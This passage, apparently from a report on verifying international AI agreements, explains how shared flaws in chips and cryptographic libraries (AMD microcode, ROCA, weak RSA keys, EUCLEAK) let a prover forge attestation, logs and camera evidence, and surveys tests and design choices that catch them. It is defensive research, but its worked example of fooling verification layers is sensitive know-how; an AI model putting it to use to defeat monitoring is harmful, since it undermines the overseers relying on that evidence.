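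Every processor must contain the key to check updates, so extracting it from one chip would expose all the others. In this case the key was already public, because Google's team recognised the key from an old Zen 1 processor as the example in a document on CMAC published by NIST, the US standards agency. AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. The team used it to forge public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's, and to make updates that matched signatures AMD had given to other updates.

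Solar Designer's March message describes the fix, which replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. A verifier who had asked AMD in 2023 where this key came from might have caught the problem, but only if someone at AMD had looked up the answer and shared it.

The flaw undermined attestation because SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for isolating virtual machines, depends on the processor behaving as designed. According to AMD's advisory, the flaw could cause a loss of confidentiality and integrity for the protected machine. An attacker needs administrator control of the host, which a prover already has on its own servers.

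The flaw could also affect key generation. Google's demonstration update made RDRAND always return the number 4 but marked each 4 as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it. But the flaw let an attacker write any update, including one that marked the 4 as valid. Software in a protected virtual machine that relied on RDRAND alone would then generate keys the prover could compute, such as the key used to sign a log.

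Verifiers can tell from an attestation report whether a server has the fix. AMD lists the minimum firmware version for each processor series, and a protected virtual machine can compare the report with that list. The verifier has to reject any version below the minimum, because a server without the fix can still produce a valid report with an older version number. Different companies supply different parts of the fix. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*, Ubuntu's firmware package only adds support for attesting the fix, and the full fix requires a BIOS update from the computer's maker.

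AMD's list of affected products also changed. It added Zen 5, its newest generation, on 7 April 2025, nine weeks after the announcement. A verifier who had checked its table against the February list and stopped there would have counted its Zen 5 servers as safe. (Zen 5 servers have had other trouble with attestation, since Tom's Hardware reports a separate flaw that let researchers forge their reports.)

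The second flaw was in the RDSEED instruction on Zen 5 processors. Software that uses RDSEED has to check a flag that shows whether the processor had a random value ready. According to AMD's advisory of 23 October 2025, the instruction could return 0 too often and still set the flag for success. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction, but not the 64-bit form. One program could therefore have had a sound seed while another on the same processor had an unsound one, depending on which form each used.

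The advisory does not give the rate of false zeros. Suppose one 32-bit read in ten returned a false zero and a program needed eight reads for a 256-bit seed. If the errors were independent, one seed in 100 million would be all zeros. Errors that came in runs would be far more dangerous, because a single run could produce a whole seed of zeros. AMD says a local attacker could influence the values, which makes runs a reasonable concern.

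Before AMD's fix arrived, software could avoid the problem by using the 64-bit form, by not using the instruction, or by treating every zero as a failure and trying again. The last option adds almost no work, because a working 32-bit read returns zero only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

One processor design can spread to many kinds of product. The affected products include server, desktop and laptop processors, and embedded processors that equipment makers build into their own devices. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7055, October 2025* (2025) confirms that the fault affected two families of the company's server boards. A data centre's log server, a monitoring device and the verifier's workstation could all have had the fault despite carrying three different brand names.

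The two flaws are also connected, because one of AMD's fixes for RDSEED is a microcode update. On a server that still had the faulty signature check, a prover could load its own update and bring the zeros back.

### A worked example

Suppose a verifier relies on four kinds of evidence from a data centre. The AI chips attest to their software, a network monitor reports the traffic between them, a log lists the jobs, and a camera films the server hall. Four companies, A to D, supply the equipment. The monitor, the log server and the camera each contain the same secure element, a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and makes signatures. The names and versions here are invented.

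| Evidence | Supplier | Where the key originated | Library | Random source | Certifier | Code that checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | A | On the AI chip, at A's factory | A's firmware 5.0 | Noise circuit in the AI chip | A | Library V on the verifier's server |
| Network monitor | B | On the secure element, at B's factory | Element's library 2.4 | Noise circuit in the element | B | Library V |
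| Signed log | C | On the secure element, at installation | Element's library 2.4 | Noise circuit in the element | C | Library V |
| Camera | D | On the secure element, at D's factory | Element's library 2.4 | Noise circuit in the element | D | Library V |
| Verifier's challenges | None | No key | Library V | Verifier's operating system | None | None |

The supplier and certifier columns suggest four independent safeguards. The library column shows that three of them depend on the same code.

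If the element's library had a flaw like ROCA, the prover could compute the keys of one monitor, one log server and one camera. For 2,048-bit keys, the electricity would cost less than $3,000 by the 2017 estimate. The prover could then run a prohibited training job while the monitor's reports, the log and the pictures all showed nothing unusual.

Chip attestation is outside this group, but whether it helps depends on what it covers. If it shows only that the chips started with approved system software, the prover can leave that software alone and run the prohibited job on it. The chips' reports would be true and would not contradict the forgeries. The verifier would need attestations of the jobs themselves, or evidence from outside the table, such as an inspector's on-site power meter readings.

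All five rows depend on library V. If V had a fault in its signature check, as AMD's processors did, the verifier's server could accept false evidence from every device, and the prover would not need to compute any keys. If V generated predictable challenges, the prover could prepare answers in advance. This group is the largest but also the easiest to repair, because the verifier owns the server and does not need the prover's cooperation.

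The groups can change with the kind of flaw. Suppose D had generated the camera's key on a factory computer and copied it into the element. A flaw in how the element generates keys would no longer affect the camera, just as ROCA did not affect owners who had copied their own keys onto a YubiKey. A flaw in how the element makes signatures would still affect the camera.

### How much a shared cause matters

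Suppose that a layer fails when it accepts false evidence from a prover that is breaking the agreement. Three layers that each fail 1% of the time fail together once in a million cases if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three, that shared cause occurs in 0.1 × 0.01 of cases, or once in a thousand. The remaining failures are independent and coincide with probability 0.009³, which is less than one in a million and barely changes the total. With p for the failure rate of one layer and β for the shared fraction, the joint failure rate is

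βp + ((1 − β)p)³

| Share of failures with a common cause | All three layers fail together |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

The joint failure rate rises quickly even when the shared fraction is small. At a shared fraction of one in 10,000, the common cause accounts for half of all joint failures. At 10%, adding a fourth layer with the same common cause would leave the rate at about one in a thousand. Halving every layer's failure rate would only halve the joint rate, compared with an eightfold reduction if the layers were independent.

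In the worked example, the monitor, the log and the camera could fail from a shared cause, while the chip attestation is independent of them. At a shared fraction of 10%, all four would fail together about once in 100,000 cases. That is a thousand times more often than if all four were independent, but a hundred times less often than the three related layers would fail together. The calculation assumes the attestation can contradict the forgeries, which is true only if it covers the jobs.

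The input figures are assumptions, not measurements, and the 1% and 10% are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Debian, ROCA and the two AMD flaws prove that shared causes exist, but estimating the fraction of failures with a shared cause would require a count of all the failures without one. Published cases are also a skewed sample. Researchers have more reason to investigate a chip in millions of devices than one company's camera, which would make the shared fraction look too high. But a prover that found a shared flaw would keep it secret, which would make the fraction look too low.

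Reliability engineers in older industries estimate such fractions from records of broken pumps and power generators. AI verifiers lack similar records, and the industrial estimates would not transfer well, because a pump breaks by chance, while a prover that discovers a flaw will use it on every device that has it. A guessable key also stays guessable until somebody replaces it, so "1% of the time" has to mean something like a 1% chance that a layer has a usable flaw.

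Justifying the one-in-a-million figure would take a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause, a verifier would need to see about 30,000 failures in a row with no shared cause. Showing that the fraction is below 10% would take only 29, but hardly any of these mechanisms are in use, so there are no such failures to count. Baker and colleagues' description of the layers as "largely independent" is an expert judgement about designs. It is as consistent with a shared fraction of 1% as with one of 10%, although the joint failure rate would be ten times higher at 10%.

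## How to test keys and random number generators

Tracing shows which keys came from the same generator, and testing can show whether that generator has a flaw. Many tests need only public keys or signatures, so a verifier can run them without help from the chip maker. Each test looks for one kind of mistake, so a key can pass them all and still be guessable. The security researcher Hanno Böck maintains badkeys, an open-source tool that checks public keys for known flaws.

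### Known keys and repeated keys

The simplest test is to look up a public key in a list of keys that a faulty generator can produce. This works for the Debian bug because the lists are short enough to compute in full. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 scan that found Debian's weak keys on 31,111 SSH servers, years after the bug was fixed. The test cannot detect keys from a faulty generator that nobody has reproduced yet.

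Testers can search for repeated keys without knowing what the flaw is. Suppose a generator can produce 32,767 equally likely keys. Among 214 of its keys there are 214 × 213 / 2 = 22,791 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 32,767. The expected number of matches is therefore about 0.7, and the chance of at least one is about 50%. The number of keys needed for a given chance of a match grows with the square root of the number of possible keys.

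| Possible keys | Keys needed for an even chance of a repeat |
|---|---|
| 32,767 (15 bits) | 214 |
| About 1 million (20 bits) | 1,200 |
| About 4.3 billion (32 bits) | 77,000 |
| About 1.1 trillion (40 bits) | 1.2 million |
| About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (64 bits) | 5 billion |

A verifier who searches keys from 1,000 devices for repeats would probably find none unless the generator had fewer than about 720,000 possible keys. An attacker can exploit generators with far more, since computing a trillion elliptic-curve keys would take a few days on a hundred processor cores.

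The verifier can collect more keys by having one device generate many. It has to restart the device each time, because the Debian bug produced no repeats within one long-running program. It also has to follow the normal installation steps, because Ryan Finnie's extra debugging commands were enough to hide the bug.

Repeated keys can also have causes other than a bad random number generator. Heninger reports that more than 60% of the web and SSH servers in the 2012 scans shared a public key with another server, often because one company used the same key for many sites. About 670,000 web servers, or 5%, had a default key that the manufacturer put in every device. Only about 40,000 had repeated keys that suggested a bad random number generator. An AI verifier should not accept default keys either, since anyone who extracts the key from one device can sign for all the others.

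The same search works on signatures. In DSA and ECDSA, two signatures from one key with the same value of r almost certainly used the same nonce, which exposes the private key. The 2012 researchers used repeated nonces to recover the private keys of about 1% of the SSH servers they scanned. A verifier receives a signature with every attestation report, so it only has to store and compare the r values.

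### Shared primes

Two different RSA keys can share a prime. For example, 253 = 11 × 23 and 187 = 11 × 17 share the prime 11. A search for repeated keys would miss this, but computing the greatest common divisor of the two numbers finds it. Dividing 253 by 187 leaves 66, dividing 187 by 66 leaves 55, dividing 66 by 55 leaves 11, and dividing 55 by 11 leaves nothing, so the greatest common divisor is 11. One more division for each key gives the other primes, 23 and 17. Heninger puts the time to compute the greatest common divisor of two real 1,024-bit keys at 15 microseconds, whereas factoring one 768-bit key directly took researchers two and a half years.

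Comparing every pair is slow in a large collection, because 14 million keys make 98 trillion pairs. Comparing each key with the product of all the others is quicker. If the collection also contains 1,189 = 29 × 41, the tester compares 253 with 187 × 1,189 = 222,343 and again gets 11. Daniel Bernstein published an efficient way to organise these multiplications in 2004, and it handles 10 million keys in a few hours.

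In 2012, two teams ran this search on keys from across the internet. Heninger's team computed the private keys of 64,081 web servers (0.5%) and 2,459 SSH servers (0.03%). Most were network devices, such as routers, firewalls and server-management cards, and the team identified more than 50 manufacturers.

Many of these devices generated their keys automatically when they first started, before the operating system had collected any noise. Two devices of the same model could begin with the same random numbers and find the same first prime. OpenSSL mixes the time in seconds into its generator as it works, so the devices found different second primes if their clocks differed by then. The team reproduced this in an experiment. A server-management card from IBM had a cruder fault and could choose from only nine primes, which make 36 possible keys.

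Manufacturers repeated the mistake after the test was published. In a follow-up study of 81.2 million keys collected between 2010 and 2016, Heninger and two colleagues found that Huawei had introduced the flaw into its products in 2014.

Taiwan's national ID cards show how much a search for shared primes can miss. The cards generate RSA keys internally, and the government publishes the public keys in a directory. In *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013) searched more than 2 million of the 1,024-bit keys and found 103 that shared primes. One prime appeared in 46 keys. In binary, it was two ones followed by hundreds of zeros, with a few other digits at the end. Apparently the card's random number generator had returned only zeros, and the card had set the top two bits to one and taken the next prime.

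Other shared primes repeated a short pattern, such as 001, over their whole length. The researchers listed 164 primes of this kind and divided every key by each one, which broke 18 more keys. Trying slightly longer patterns broke another four. The researchers then used Coppersmith's method, which also breaks ROCA keys, to find primes that nearly matched a pattern. In total they broke 184 keys, and 81 of those shared no prime with any other key.

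When the researchers reported the shared primes, the authorities replaced only the cards that had them. Bernstein and colleagues argue that one repeated prime is evidence against every key from that type of card. They note that if the cards had put their serial numbers into the top bits of each prime, no two keys would have shared a prime, but an attacker could still have predicted the primes.

### Remainders

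ROCA keys rarely repeat or share primes, but they can be recognized by their remainders, which are always 1 or 10 modulo 11 and 1, 10 or 26 modulo 37. A sound key fits both patterns only one time in 60. If three keys from the same product all fit, chance is a poor explanation, because three sound keys would do so only one time in 60³ = 216,000.

These two checks don't need a cryptographic library, which is useful if the verifier doubts its own. For 11, the verifier starts from the last digit, alternately adds and subtracts the digits, and finds the remainder when the result is divided by 11. For 37, the verifier splits the number into groups of three digits from the right, adds them up, and finds the remainder when the sum is divided by 37. This works because 1,000 leaves remainder 1 on division by 37. A patient inspector could do both checks on paper for a 2,048-bit key, which has 617 digits.

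CRoCS, which published tools for the full test, advises owners to generate a new key on the device and test it, because they cannot tell from a product's name which library it contains. Owners should also test the keys already in use.

A verifier can also use the test to check a vendor's claims. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that the flaw did not affect the endorsement keys in its TPMs, because the factory generated them with a slower method. If so, the endorsement keys were safe even in TPMs that later generated vulnerable keys. A verifier can check this by testing the endorsement public key.

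A tester who had never heard of ROCA could have found the pattern by counting the different remainders that keys leave when divided by a small prime. Ten sound keys would leave at most two different remainders modulo 11 only about one time in 217,000, but ten Infineon keys always leave at most two. The same test would reveal any other generator that avoids some remainders. Debian's keys would pass because their primes had no such pattern.

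### Primes that are too close together

An RSA key can be weak even if its primes came from good random numbers. In 1643, Pierre de Fermat described a way to factor a number whose two factors are close together. Any product N of two odd numbers can be written as a² − b², where a is the midpoint between the factors and b is the distance from a to each factor. An attacker tries successive values of a, starting just above the square root of N, until a² − N is a perfect square.

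To factor N = 253, Fermat's method starts just above the square root of N, which is about 15.9. Trying a = 16 gives 256 − 253 = 3, which is not a square. Trying a = 17 gives 289 − 253 = 36 = 6², so the factors are 17 − 6 = 11 and 17 + 6 = 23. If the two primes are independent random 1,024-bit numbers, their midpoint is so far from the square root of N that the search is infeasible. But a programmer might pick one random starting point and take the next two primes after it. These are usually no more than a few thousand apart, and Fermat's method finds them on the first try.

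Böck ran this test on large collections of public keys and found vulnerable ones from Canon and Fujifilm printers. Böck's *Fermat Attack on RSA* (2022) traces both companies' weak keys to the Basic Crypto Module, part of a library from the company Rambus. He first described the Canon and Rambus problems as unrelated but later corrected this. Other products that use the module may have the same flaw.

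According to Böck, 100 attempts are enough to break any 2,048-bit key whose primes differ by less than about 2⁵¹⁷. Two independent random primes are that close less than once in 2⁵⁰⁰ cases, so the test almost never raises a false alarm. Let's Encrypt, which issues free web certificates, now refuses such keys. The test rarely catches other flaws, since the primes in ROCA and Debian keys are normally far apart.

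### Regular blocks of zeros

In June 2026, the security company Trail of Bits and Böck announced that they had broken hundreds of keys with a new kind of flaw. Böck had searched his collection for RSA keys whose N contained unusually many zeros in binary, and found some with blocks of zeros at regular intervals. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* traces most of these keys to CompleteFTP, a program for transferring files.

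Programs store very large numbers as a row of smaller blocks, and CompleteFTP used 32-bit blocks. A 1,024-bit prime takes 32 blocks, so the program needed 128 random bytes to fill them. It requested only 32 bytes and copied one into each block. The other 24 bits of every block stayed zero, except for one bit that the program set to give the number its full length.

A prime built this way still has about 250 bits of entropy, far too much to guess. The zeros help the attacker in another way. Suppose a program stores numbers in blocks of three decimal digits but fills only the last digit of each. It might produce the primes 1,009 and 2,003, so N = 2,021,027. The blocks of N are 2, 21 and 27. Using them as coefficients gives

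2x² + 21x + 27 = (x + 9)(2x + 3)

Setting x = 1,000 on the right gives 1,009 and 2,003. Factoring an expression like this is easy even when it has dozens of terms. With ordinary primes, the products of the blocks would be larger than 1,000 and carry into the next block, so the expression would not factor this way. Real keys need an extra step because of the additional bit.

The same function generated CompleteFTP's DSA private keys, which are only 160 bits long. Each key has five blocks with one random byte each, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys, or 40 bits of entropy. A search for repeated keys would have needed 1.2 million of them to have a 50% chance of finding a match.

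Trail of Bits recovered the private keys for 603 RSA and 74 DSA public keys from CompleteFTP. It also broke 26 RSA keys with a different pattern, in blocks of 128 bits. These keys came from certificates of several large organisations, including Yahoo and Verizon, and from some devices running NetApp software. Trail of Bits could not identify the product that generated them. The certificates have expired, and the companies have not helped to identify it.

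The researchers generated new RSA keys with a trial copy of the current version of CompleteFTP, but the keys were sound because the company had switched to a standard library in 2019. They found the faulty function only by decompiling the program. Many customers had updated the software but kept their old keys. A verifier who tests a new device can similarly miss flawed keys on older devices that now run the same firmware.

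### What gets past the tests

Four of the tests work only on RSA keys, because they look for structure in N.

| Test | What the tester needs | Works for ECDSA? | Weak keys it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known weak keys | One public key | Yes | Keys from a faulty generator that nobody has reproduced |
| Repeated keys | Hundreds of keys or more | Yes | ROCA keys |
| Shared primes | Many RSA keys | No | 81 of the 184 broken Taiwanese keys |
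| Remainders | One key for a known pattern, about ten for a new one like ROCA's | No | Debian keys |
| Fermat's method | One RSA key | No | ROCA keys |
| Blocks of zeros | One RSA key | No | Debian keys |
| Repeated nonces | Two signatures that used the same nonce | Yes | Keys whose nonces are guessable but do not repeat |

Most attestation keys that an AI verifier would see are ECDSA keys. A pattern in an ECDSA private key leaves no visible trace in the public key, so a tester would have to guess the pattern before testing for it. Moving from RSA to ECDSA removes the structure that made ROCA exploitable, but outsiders also lose the tests they have used most successfully.

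Testing the random numbers doesn't solve the problem either. Statistical tests look for patterns such as unequal numbers of ones and zeros or too many long runs. Hashed output passes these tests even if the generator has very few possible starting values, as Debian's did. A tester would detect the flaw only by collecting enough outputs to find repeats, or by guessing how the numbers were generated.

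Tests work better on the raw noise, before any hashing. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that Taiwan's cards had not tested their noise before generating keys. A simple check for long runs of zeros would have stopped a card from generating a key after its noise source failed. The researchers also criticised the cards for not hashing the noise, but hashing alone would have hidden the patterns that helped them find more weak keys, without adding any entropy. A verifier would need samples of the raw noise, and getting them normally requires the chip maker's help.

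#### Deliberate weaknesses

Dual_EC_DRBG shows how a designer can hide a weakness from every test. The generator uses two fixed public numbers, P and Q, which in the real design are points on an elliptic curve. It keeps a secret state s, outputs Qˢ and replaces the state with Pˢ. For any suitable P and Q, some number e satisfies P = Qᵉ. Someone who knows e can compute the generator's next state by raising an output to the power e, since (Qˢ)ᵉ = (Qᵉ)ˢ = Pˢ.

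In an example modulo 23, Q = 2 and e = 3, so P = 2³ = 8. If the state is 4, the output is 2⁴ = 16 and the next state is 8⁴ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 2. An attacker who knows e and sees the 16 can compute 16³ = 4,096, which gives the same state, 2, and predict that the next output will be 2² = 4. In the real generator, each output leaves out 16 bits, so the attacker has at most 65,536 cases to try.

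Nobody can calculate e from P and Q at their real size, but whoever chose them could have picked Q and e first and then computed P. The device works the same way whether or not anyone knows e, so testing it cannot show whether someone does. A verifier would have to find out how the designers chose P and Q. Heninger's list of random number disasters includes one involving Dual_EC_DRBG, in which somebody inserted malicious code into the ScreenOS software on Juniper's firewalls.

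Key generation can hide a similar trapdoor. A manufacturer could have each chip compute its "random" seed from its serial number and a secret that only the manufacturer knows. The keys would look random to everyone else. An engineer who extracted the secret from one chip could compute all the keys, so a careful attacker would put only a public key in the chip. The chip would use it to encrypt information about each private key it generates, then hide the result in the public key that goes with it, for example in the leading digits of N. Only the attacker, who holds the private key matching the one in the chip, could decrypt it. In the 1990s, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung named this kind of attack kleptography. Inspecting the chip's design might reveal the extra code, but testing its public keys would not.

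#### Keys that outsiders cannot collect

Researchers found most of the flaws above in large public collections of keys, such as certificate logs, internet scans and key servers. No comparable collection exists for TPMs, power meters or surveillance cameras, so a flaw in a sensor's key generator could go unnoticed for much longer than one in a web server. Trail of Bits warns that its counts do not show how common the flaw is, because most of its data came from RSA keys on SSH servers.

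The verifier of an AI agreement can build its own collection of public keys by recording each device's key when the device is installed. The collection will be small if the agreement covers few devices, so verifiers would benefit from pooling keys from several agreements or asking manufacturers for keys from the same product line. The prover should not choose which keys the verifier sees, because it could leave out the ones that repeat.

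### Whether certification helps

Governments and large companies often rely on security certificates when they buy chips. The two most relevant schemes here are FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic products, and Common Criteria, an international scheme. Under Common Criteria, accredited laboratories examine a product, and a national agency, such as Germany's BSI, issues the certificate.

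Certification did not prevent the main failures in hardware. Taiwan's faulty cards were sold as meeting FIPS 140-2. CRoCS found ROCA in products certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, some of them at one of the higher Common Criteria levels. Infineon replied that BSI had certified the prime-generating function after "thorough reviews", and that nobody knew of or found a mathematical weakness during certification.

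ROCA's discoverers argued that the certification process itself encouraged such mistakes. Common Criteria gives a product extra credit if its design is hard for attackers to obtain, which rewards manufacturers for secrecy. The discoverers recommended open designs, because secrecy can delay the discovery of a flaw until many more products have it. Bernstein and Lange asked whether BSI had never requested a justification for the way Infineon generated primes, or had accepted a flawed one. They wrote that Böck had apparently asked BSI for comment and received no answer.

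The security company RSA defended Infineon in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), which says that Infineon had probably been diligent and that the flaw was "subtle, but critical". The attack was hard to find, but a laboratory would have seen the bias behind it by generating a few dozen keys on the chip and counting their remainders. The laboratory could then have asked why a certified generator avoided most of the possible values.

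Ansper (2017) pointed out in an Estonian talk about ROCA, on a slide headed "Certified is not Secure", that certificates do not promise security against all known and unknown threats. This is a fair description of what the laboratories do, but this limit makes a certificate much less useful to a verifier whose opponent is looking for unknown threats.

A second flaw in Infineon's library became public in 2024, when *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to extract an ECDSA private key from a YubiKey 5 by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. To sign, the chip has to divide by the nonce, and Infineon's code did this with a version of the repeated division used to find gcd(187, 253) above. How long the steps take depends on the numbers, so the timing reveals information about the nonce. Infineon tried to prevent this by first multiplying the nonce by a random number, but that number was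 too short.

Roche needed a few minutes of measurements, about a day of computation and equipment that he thinks need not cost more than about €10,000. The keys themselves were sound, so no test on public keys could have found the problem. The flaw had been in Infineon's library for about 14 years, during which products containing the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Many of these were for renewed certificates on the same family of chips, under the same rules and largely from the same agency, so each evaluation was likely to miss whatever the previous one had missed.

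Roche advises ordinary users to keep using their tokens, since an attacker would have to get hold of a token first. But in an AI agreement, the prover already has the chips. Roche did not have to open the chip's package, so tamper-evident chip packaging might not reveal the attack, though a seal on the server would. He demonstrated the full attack on a YubiKey and a smart card. On an Infineon TPM, he found strong signs of the same weakness but did not extract a key.

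Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its security chips were affected. It wrote a fix and offered to send Roche a repaired TPM, but he declined because he could not check the fix without the source code. He left that check to the certification laboratories, which do see the code. The strongest argument for certification is that, when designs are closed, these laboratories may be the only independent people who can read the code.

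heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI did respond this time, issuing three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with updated software and saying that Germany's identity card was not vulnerable. BSI was still analysing other products. In the meantime, Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) had confirmed that the flaw also affected its iShield Key 1.

A certificate is still useful for tracing. Roche used public certification documents to work out which Infineon chips contained which version of the library. The parties to an AI agreement could ask the laboratories to do more than the current schemes require, such as generating thousands of keys on each chip, running every test in this section and publishing the results.

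### Reviewing code with AI

AI tools have started to find flaws in cryptographic libraries that human reviewers missed. In September 2025, OpenSSL disclosed a timing leak in its implementation of SM2, a Chinese signature algorithm, on 64-bit ARM processors. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that uses AI to search code for vulnerabilities, had reported the leak, which could have exposed private keys. AISLE says its system also found all twelve of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in January 2026.

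Most of the twelve were errors in the way OpenSSL reads files and messages, so they don't show that AI can reliably find a badly designed key generator. AI tools seem well able to catch a mistake like CompleteFTP's, where the program requests a quarter of the random bytes it needs. ROCA would be harder to find, since the reviewer would have to notice that the powers of 65537 miss most remainders and understand why that matters. The tools still would not be able to find the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG, because the code does not contain the secret number.

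AI review is also easiest when the source code is open. The prover can then run the same tools on it and may find a flaw first. The verifier therefore has good reason to have the libraries in its design reviewed before the devices generate their keys, and again whenever a much better reviewing tool appears.

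## How to design keys and signatures that survive one flawed library

Tracing and testing will miss some flaws, so the designers of a verification system also have to limit the damage one flaw can do. They can build every layer on one open library that many experts have reviewed, which makes a flaw less likely, or use a different library in each layer, so that a flaw in one does not affect the others.

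### The case for one library

Cryptographic code is hard to write, even for specialists. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, studied 312 vulnerabilities disclosed in eight open-source libraries between 2010 and 2020. OpenSSL's developers introduced at least one vulnerability for every thousand lines of code they added. Cryptographic libraries gained vulnerabilities up to three times as fast as the other software in the comparison, and a vulnerability could typically be exploited for about four years before a fix came out. Using three libraries instead of one means more code that could contain mistakes, and a less popular library would have fewer people looking for them.

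Only 27% of the vulnerabilities concerned the cryptography itself, and more were memory-handling errors. The published version of the study, *Cryptography in the Wild* (2024), reports that memory errors caused or worsened 48% of the vulnerabilities in libraries written in C and C++. A single library written in a language that prevents such errors could avoid many of these vulnerabilities, and its reviewers could concentrate on the mathematics.

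CompleteFTP's RSA keys stopped being weak in March 2019, when the company replaced its own code with Microsoft's standard functions. The company kept using its own code for DSA keys until December 2023, and Trail of Bits found that those keys stayed weak until then. Until this year, the Linux edition also set every private exponent to 65537, which is easy to guess. Good libraries do not protect a program that misuses them. Blessing and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 17% of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities were in libraries, and most of the rest came from programs that used a library wrongly.

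### The case for several

Reviewing a library makes flaws less likely but does not limit how many systems a flaw affects. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL exposed the memory of up to 66% of all websites. OpenSSL was already open source and widely used in 2006, when Debian's patch disabled its random number generator.

Neither the Debian bug nor ROCA affected systems that used a different key generator. Debian could still sign its warning with GnuPG, and Estonians could still sign documents with their phones, though nobody had planned either as a backup.

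Using separate libraries can make the prover less likely to forge every layer but more likely to forge at least one. As a rough example, suppose a heavily reviewed library has a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw, and three less reviewed ones have a 5% chance each. If all three layers use the reviewed library, the prover can forge all of them in 1% of cases. If each layer uses a different one of the less reviewed libraries, and a tenth of the flaws are common to all three, the prover can forge every layer in about 0.5% of cases. But the chance that it can forge at least one layer rises from 1% to about 13%.

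A verifier that investigates every contradiction between layers would accept this trade, because one uncompromised layer is enough to expose the others. Whether separate libraries are worthwhile depends on how many flaws they share. If they share a tenth of their flaws, they stop being worthwhile once each is about ten times as likely to have a flaw as the reviewed library. If they share half, the limit is about twice as likely.

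### How often separately written programs fail together

Engineers were already arguing about this in the 1980s. Some aircraft and railway systems ran several programs that separate teams had written from the same specification. With three or more programs, the system could take the majority answer. Engineers called this N-version programming, and their reliability estimates assumed the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

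Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. The program had to evaluate 15 geometric conditions on radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the mistakes the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked 28th program.

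Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

For example, a Virginia student's program failed on 323 of 1,000,000 inputs and an Irvine student's failed on 936. If the failures were independent, the two programs would be expected to fail together on about 0.3 inputs (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). The Irvine program actually failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

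About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there.

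#### Objections and replies

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the work a casual classroom exercise that had produced poor programs. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were far more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. The critics also said 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that these tests only decided which programs could enter the experiment, and that the students had already tested their own work.

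The critics mainly argued that a stricter development process would have prevented the shared faults. In a later UCLA experiment, teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages, and the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson objected that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, seemingly unrelated faults had often caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

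This reply is convincing, because a NASA-led group that included one of the critics then ran the same test on 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. However, all these programs were small, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

Using several versions still helped a good deal. Groups of three of their programs, voting by majority, failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. Based on their failure counts, the groups would have failed on only about one in a million if the programs had failed independently. Reliability estimates that assumed independence would therefore have been wrong by a factor of nearly 40. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, went further and argued that no experiment could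 justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

#### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave 23 models the 1986 specification and asked each to implement it once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

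| Measure | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, majority of three | 40 | 131 |

The AI programs failed less often than the students' programs individually but more often in groups of three. Voting reduced the students' failures about 17-fold and the AI programs' only threefold. Most AI failures came from one mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs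 from several companies' agents. Nearly a third of the groups of three had at least one failure, and most of those failed on the same 419 or so inputs.

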